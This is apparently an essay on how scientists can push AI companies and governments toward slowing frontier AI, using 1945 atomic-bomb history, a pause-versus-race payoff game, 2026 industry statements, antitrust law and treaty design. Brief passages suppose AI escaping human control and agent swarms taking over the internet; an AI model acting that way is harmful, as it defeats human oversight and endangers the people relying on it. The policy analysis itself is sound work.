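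In May 2021 another 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident were still possible. The next month *The Lancet* published a fuller account of Daszak's interests. Many virologists still think the virus came from animals, and they may well be right. But people who believed scientists were hiding something often cited the earlier *Lancet* letter, and it made even good evidence for a natural origin easier to dismiss.

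Claiming that all experts agree can badly damage trust in a letter's organisers if a serious dissenter then appears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener is 90 percent sure the organisers are honest. Suppose also that when organisers claim full agreement, the chance that a serious dissenter will appear is 5 percent if they are honest and 90 percent if they are dishonest. If a dissenter appears, the listener's confidence should fall to (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 33 percent. If the organisers had said that most experts agreed but some didn't, a dissenter would be expected, and the listener would have no reason to trust them less.

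Joint letters on AI print only the names of people who agreed, so readers can easily misjudge how much scientists disagree. The organisers could report how many scientists they asked, and invite two or three of those who declined to sign to give their reasons in a paragraph below the signatures. Reporters would then see the dissent and the number of people behind each view on the same page. Russell did something similar in 1955, when he used footnotes to record the reservations of some signers.

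## Getting companies and governments to act

Even a believable warning has no effect if the people in charge can ignore it without consequences. The physicists who built the atomic bomb learned this in the summer of 1945, when they knew more about the weapon than anyone else but had almost no say in how the government used it.

### Chicago, 1945

James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, joined the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to someone in high office. He did so in June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that other countries would soon build bombs, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. It proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. Its larger aim, in a passage the Carnegie Endowment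 quotes, was an agreement on "effective international control".

The government already had its own scientific advisers. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes a Scientific Panel, made up of Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, that connected the laboratories with the policymakers. Five days after the Franck Report, the panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) concluded that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. The panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", although its members also said they had no special competence in political or military questions. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could therefore cite four of the country's most eminent physicists.

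Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, tried again with a petition to President Truman. In a cover letter, he told colleagues at other laboratories that people condemned Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that scientists on the project would have less excuse for silence (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). He and 69 others signed the final version on 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test.

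The petition had to go through the army. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to an officer, who gave it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves disliked Szilard and didn't send it on to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, until August. Stimson was in Europe with Truman, so an assistant marked the petition "Secret" and filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. The public couldn't read the Franck Report until 1946, and *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that government censors had cut parts of it.

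By then the scientists had little to bargain with, because the bomb was almost finished. Joseph Rotblat had left the project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany wasn't close to a bomb, but he agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and the work carried on without him. The scientists had much more success after the war, when they could speak in public. They lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the army a large role in nuclear research, and the law passed in 1946 put a civilian commission in charge.

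### What company scientists can do

AI companies need their scientists for each new model, and those scientists can move to a rival within weeks. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board took him back within five days. No group of AI scientists has shown more power over a company, though they used it to protect their chief executive rather than to slow AI development. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and it is unclear how much that influenced them.

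Staff have also changed what a company works on. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025, when fewer employees were willing or able to protest.

A single resignation is weaker, but it can attract attention at the right moment. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown a few days later. Given its length, he had probably started it before Coxon left, so the resignation is more likely to have affected how people received the essay than what it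 said.

Resigning also harms safety, because the most worried people tend to leave first. If three of the four people who would object to a dangerous training run have gone, the run is more likely to go ahead. Scientists can avoid this by staying in the job and refusing a particular task, which works best when only a few people can do it. For example, a company would find it awkward to release a model if all the scientists who sign off its safety tests had refused to do so.

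Shares in the company complicate each of these choices. A researcher with $10 million in shares that she can't yet sell has a strong reason not to damage the company. Once she has sold them, she can easily afford to leave. A stock market listing like the one Anthropic has reportedly filed for could therefore free many people to say what they think.

Confidentiality terms can keep people quiet after they leave a company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the *AI 2027* scenario, refused, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it wouldn't take anyone's shares. California's Senate Bill 53 now protects some whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, mainly staff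 whose job is to manage serious safety risks, so other researchers who notice something alarming may have less protection.

Automated research threatens the scientists' leverage more than any contract does. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and uses 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human effort, as OpenAI did in August. If 100 researchers walked out and the agents couldn't work without people to direct them, the company would lose 10 percent of its research effort. If the agents could carry on alone, it would lose 100 of 4,100 workdays of effort each day, or about 2.4 percent. OpenAI's agents still needed human help on over half of their longer tasks, so its loss today would be closer to 10 percent. Because this leverage may shrink as agents need less help, scientists who plan to refuse something one day have a good reason to say so early.

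### Why a company might race when it would rather pause

Suppose every scientist at a company persuades its chief executive that a pause would be best. The chief executive still has to guess what rivals will do. A simple game with invented scores shows how much depends on that guess. Each developer gets:

- 4 if all developers pause
- 3 if it races while all the others pause
- 2 if it races and at least one rival races too
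- 0 if it pauses while at least one rival races

Every developer's best outcome is for all of them to pause. If *q* is the chance that all the others pause, a developer that pauses can expect a payoff of 4q, because it gets 4 if they all pause and nothing if any of them races. A developer that races gets 3 if all the others pause and 2 otherwise, so it can expect 3q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + q. Pausing is better only if 4q is more than 2 + q, so *q* has to be above 2/3.

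That threshold is harder to reach with more rivals, because *q* is the chance that all of them pause. If each of four rivals is 90 percent likely to pause, *q* is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, which is just too low. The developer would expect 2.62 from pausing and 2.66 from racing, so it would race even though it trusted each rival a great deal. To choose pausing, it would need to be about 67 percent sure of a single rival, 90.4 percent sure of each of four, or 95.6 percent sure of each of nine.

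These figures assume that rivals decide independently. If all four would follow the same signal, such as a joint announcement on a fixed day, the chance that they all pause could be as high as 90 percent, and pausing would clearly be the better choice. So a public event that every company watches can be useful even if the companies learn nothing new about the danger from it.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*q* on average. That is always more than the 4*q* from pausing, because *q* can't exceed 1. Each developer then races even if it is certain that the others will pause, and they all end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When racing alone is worth 3, it is an assurance game, where the players mainly need to be sure that the others will pause too.

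Whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5 depends largely on what a developer believes about AI. A developer who thinks a rushed superintelligence might escape control will value building it first much less than one who thinks it would be safe and hugely profitable. Evidence about loss of control could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any new law, and providing that evidence may be scientists' most useful contribution.

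If verification quickly reveals that a rival is racing, a developer that has paused can start again before it falls far behind, and might get 1.5 points instead of 0. A penalty lowers the reward for racing. If a developer that cheats has a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing 2.4 points, the expected penalty is 1.2 points.

| Racing alone pays | A developer that pauses while a rival races gets | Expected penalty for racing | When pausing pays |
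|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | None | If *q* is above 2/3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | None | If *q* is above 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | None | Never |
| 5 | 1.5 | None | Never |
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 | If *q* is above 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Always |

When the payoff for racing alone is 3, monitoring is enough. A developer with four rivals then needs about 76 percent trust in each, down from 90.4 percent. When the payoff is 5, monitoring without penalties achieves nothing, because the developer wants to cheat even if everyone else is honest. Monitoring and penalties together make pausing the best choice whatever the others do.

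Real companies aren't identical, and the leader may give up more than the others. They also face this choice repeatedly, so a company that cheats this year can expect less cooperation next year. Both facts affect the numbers, but a company still needs a way to know what its rivals are doing, and engineers have tested most of the tools for that only on a small scale.

### What the companies said in 2026

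In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. Since 2023, its safety policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pushing ahead, which in the game amounts to refusing to risk getting 0.

That reasoning is sound if Anthropic's rivals wouldn't have followed, but a unilateral promise was also a way to find out whether they would. Anthropic's promise had been public for more than two years, and other companies had copied parts of the policy behind it. When Anthropic withdrew the promise, rivals had less reason to expect it to show restraint.

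On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He wanted companies to slow how quickly AI becomes more capable so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed the same day, within nine hours according to Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

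This was the closest yet to a joint announcement that could coordinate rivals' decisions. In 2023, Musk was the only one of these companies' heads who signed the letter asking for a pause. Now each chief executive learned that the others were willing to say they wanted to go slower, which should have raised *q* a little, although agreeing with an essay doesn't commit anyone to a date or a limit.

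The September essay proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while still restricting exports of advanced chips. The last step is difficult because the United States would be asking China to cooperate on pace while trying to keep it behind, and Chinese officials may see the safety proposal as another attempt to do that.

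At the end of November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider system for controlling the pace of frontier AI development. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

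A fixed wait has the advantage of mattering more as research gets faster. If building a new generation takes 180 days, a 75-day wait reduces the number of generations a year from about 2 to 1.4. If AI can do the work in 30 days, the same wait reduces the number from about 12 to 3.5. However fast research becomes, there could never be more than about five generations a year. But the wait's effect depends heavily on what counts as "much stronger", because a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

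Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company, so outsiders can't use this to predict what it will do. The promise Anthropic dropped in February was much easier to check.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. President Trump's adviser David Sacks again accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", and he was partly right. If every company has to wait the same number of days, whoever is ahead when the law takes effect may stay ahead, and Anthropic is at or near the front. But the law would also let the government stop Anthropic's training runs.

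Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the commitment Anthropic had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

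Such a statement imposes a small penalty for racing, and it came when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had most to lose from bad publicity. But it singled out the company that had made the most specific proposals. If warning and then racing attracts more criticism than racing quietly, a company's easiest response is to stop warning. Comparing all the frontier companies on the same few commitments every six months would give each of them a reason to improve.

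### Competition law

American antitrust law usually forbids competitors to agree to produce less, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society said that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept this as a defence.

Six days after the September calls, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in California on behalf of subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint cites the chief executives' posts of 12 September and the statement that company employees signed in July, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally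 slow".

The plaintiffs object only to an agreement between rivals, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. But a company that pauses alone scores 0 in the game. The suit may fail, because courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public might not be enough. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a slowdown harmed them, and so far it is hard to show that one has happened.

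Even a weak lawsuit can discourage scientists from talking to colleagues elsewhere. Any company lawyer who has read this complaint will be wary of letting a chief scientist sign another public letter about the pace of AI development, because the signature can be used as evidence.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Legally, talking about safety is very different from jointly limiting development. By letting people confuse the two requests, the companies made it easier for opponents to reject the narrow one.

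The request for an antitrust exemption met opposition from several directions. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that lobby for new rules and an exemption at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking for himself, but the FTC enforces antitrust law and is also investigating AI safety (Gold, 2026, *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) called the request a ruse. Some senators had been more sympathetic, and earlier in the year had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

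The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts of different political views about an exemption. Most rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One pointed out that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. Another preferred direct regulation of frontier AI. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't give the number of replies, so the responses shouldn't be read as a poll.

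Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. American law does offer several openings:

- **A business review letter.** Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. Private customers can still sue.
- **A standards body.** Competitors can agree on technical standards, such as how to run a safety test, if the process is open and fair.
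- **Registered joint research.** Companies that notify the government of a joint project face only ordinary damages if they lose a lawsuit, rather than triple damages.
- **Joint lobbying.** Competitors may ask the government together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

Competition law leaves some room for companies to share test methods, report incidents and warn one another about weaknesses. A private agreement to cap the size of training runs would be hard to fit into any of these categories. If a law set the cap, companies could obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves, so competition law gives anyone who wants a joint pause a reason to seek legislation.

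An organiser can reduce the legal risk in the meantime. Scientists from rival companies could discuss hazards and test results with a competition lawyer present, keep release dates and prices off the agenda, and let a university or a government institute hold any sensitive data. Each company can then decide separately how fast to develop its AI.

### What governments have answered

The United States could do more than any other country on its own, because it has authority over most frontier companies. President Trump has generally rejected regulation. In September he called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and in November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". But he has also said he doesn't mind guardrails if they leave America ahead of China, and he has set up a task force on the subject.

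The Trump administration has nonetheless interfered with particular models. Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, reports that in June the White House pushed for limits on the two companies' newest models, an abrupt policy change that drew heavy criticism. Such restrictions can work quickly, but companies can't plan around them, and other countries can't rely on them because a president can lift them overnight.

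Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including a good number of Republicans. Scientists who want a bill would therefore do well to spend their time persuading Republicans.

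Elsewhere, governments have called for much the same measures that scientists had proposed at the Venice and Shanghai dialogues. On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, published a joint call, described in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They asked companies to have their models tested before release, with qualified outsiders given enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds.

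The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign the September call. Seven weeks later, Britain, France and Japan signed the weaker Paris Declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, although some early press reports gave other totals. The September call proposed mandatory tests, whereas in Paris developers agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The call also proposed a new international body, which the declaration replaced with a promise to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

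The Paris text goes further in some places. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That matters because the break-ins of 2026 happened before release. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company staff, which would help scientists who have no protection under California's law. The signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format. However, the declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, and neither Google nor Meta signed it.

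American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September, the White House announced an official dialogue and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be. China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in its written statement. The hotline is the most useful result so far, since each side could use it to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

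On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework with independent oversight, though he can't force them to do it. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, which have signed neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration. It also works by consensus, so the United States could remove anything it disliked.

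The table compares these responses with what scientists have asked for. "Binding" means that a company or country breaks the law if it doesn't comply.

| What scientists asked for | Closest response by governments | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | The 21-country call; evaluation duties in the EU's AI Act | Only the AI Act |
| Reports of serious incidents | AI Act; California's Senate Bill 53; Paris Declaration; US–China hotline | Only the two laws |
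| An international body for standards | 21 countries ask UN members to consider one | No |
| Agreed red lines | American and Chinese remarks about human control | No |
| Power to halt dangerous development | The EU can restrict a model's sale; the White House has pressed companies to limit models | The EU's power is, but it covers the market and not training |
| Tools for pacing AI development | No clear response | No |
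| A ban on superintelligence | None | No |

The binding entries all come from the EU and California. Since August the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. If one point in the pausing game were worth €10 billion, that fine would be a penalty of 0.09 points. When racing alone is worth 5 points, the penalty must be more than 1 point to stop a company from racing. Losing European customers would be a far more serious threat. The AI Act also exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover the internal work where the 2026 break-ins began.

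### What a treaty would have to do

The Franck committee's hope for international control failed within eighteen months. In June 1946 the United States proposed that a UN authority should control dangerous nuclear materials and plants. America would give up its bombs only after inspections and sanctions were working, and no country could veto the sanctions. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government feared that it would give something up and the other wouldn't. A developer in the game won't pause for the same reason.

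The main treaty on AI so far is the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on frontier AI.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone offers a better model. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, had joined. Until then, a country that signed did not have to limit its use of them. Members also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive.

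The same clause would change the pausing game. Suppose each developer is asked to sign a promise to pause that takes effect only if all the others sign. A developer that signs gets 4 if everyone else does. Otherwise it keeps racing and gets 2, so it never gets 0. A developer that refuses always gets 2, because nobody pauses without it. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, even if a developer would get 5 by racing while the others paused. No developer would have to go first, but some might sign and then cheat, so the promise would still need the monitoring and penalties described above.

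Companies could run into antitrust law if they signed such a promise with one another, but governments could sign it as a treaty and each impose it on their own companies. An AI treaty might take effect once it covered countries with, say, 90 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, so both the United States and China would have to join. Diplomats can write the clause about who has to join, but they would need scientists to write the annexes defining what a pause covers, how much computing power triggers it, how inspectors would detect a hidden training run, and what evidence would be enough to end the pause. American and Chinese scientists could start drafting those annexes now, before either government has agreed to negotiate.
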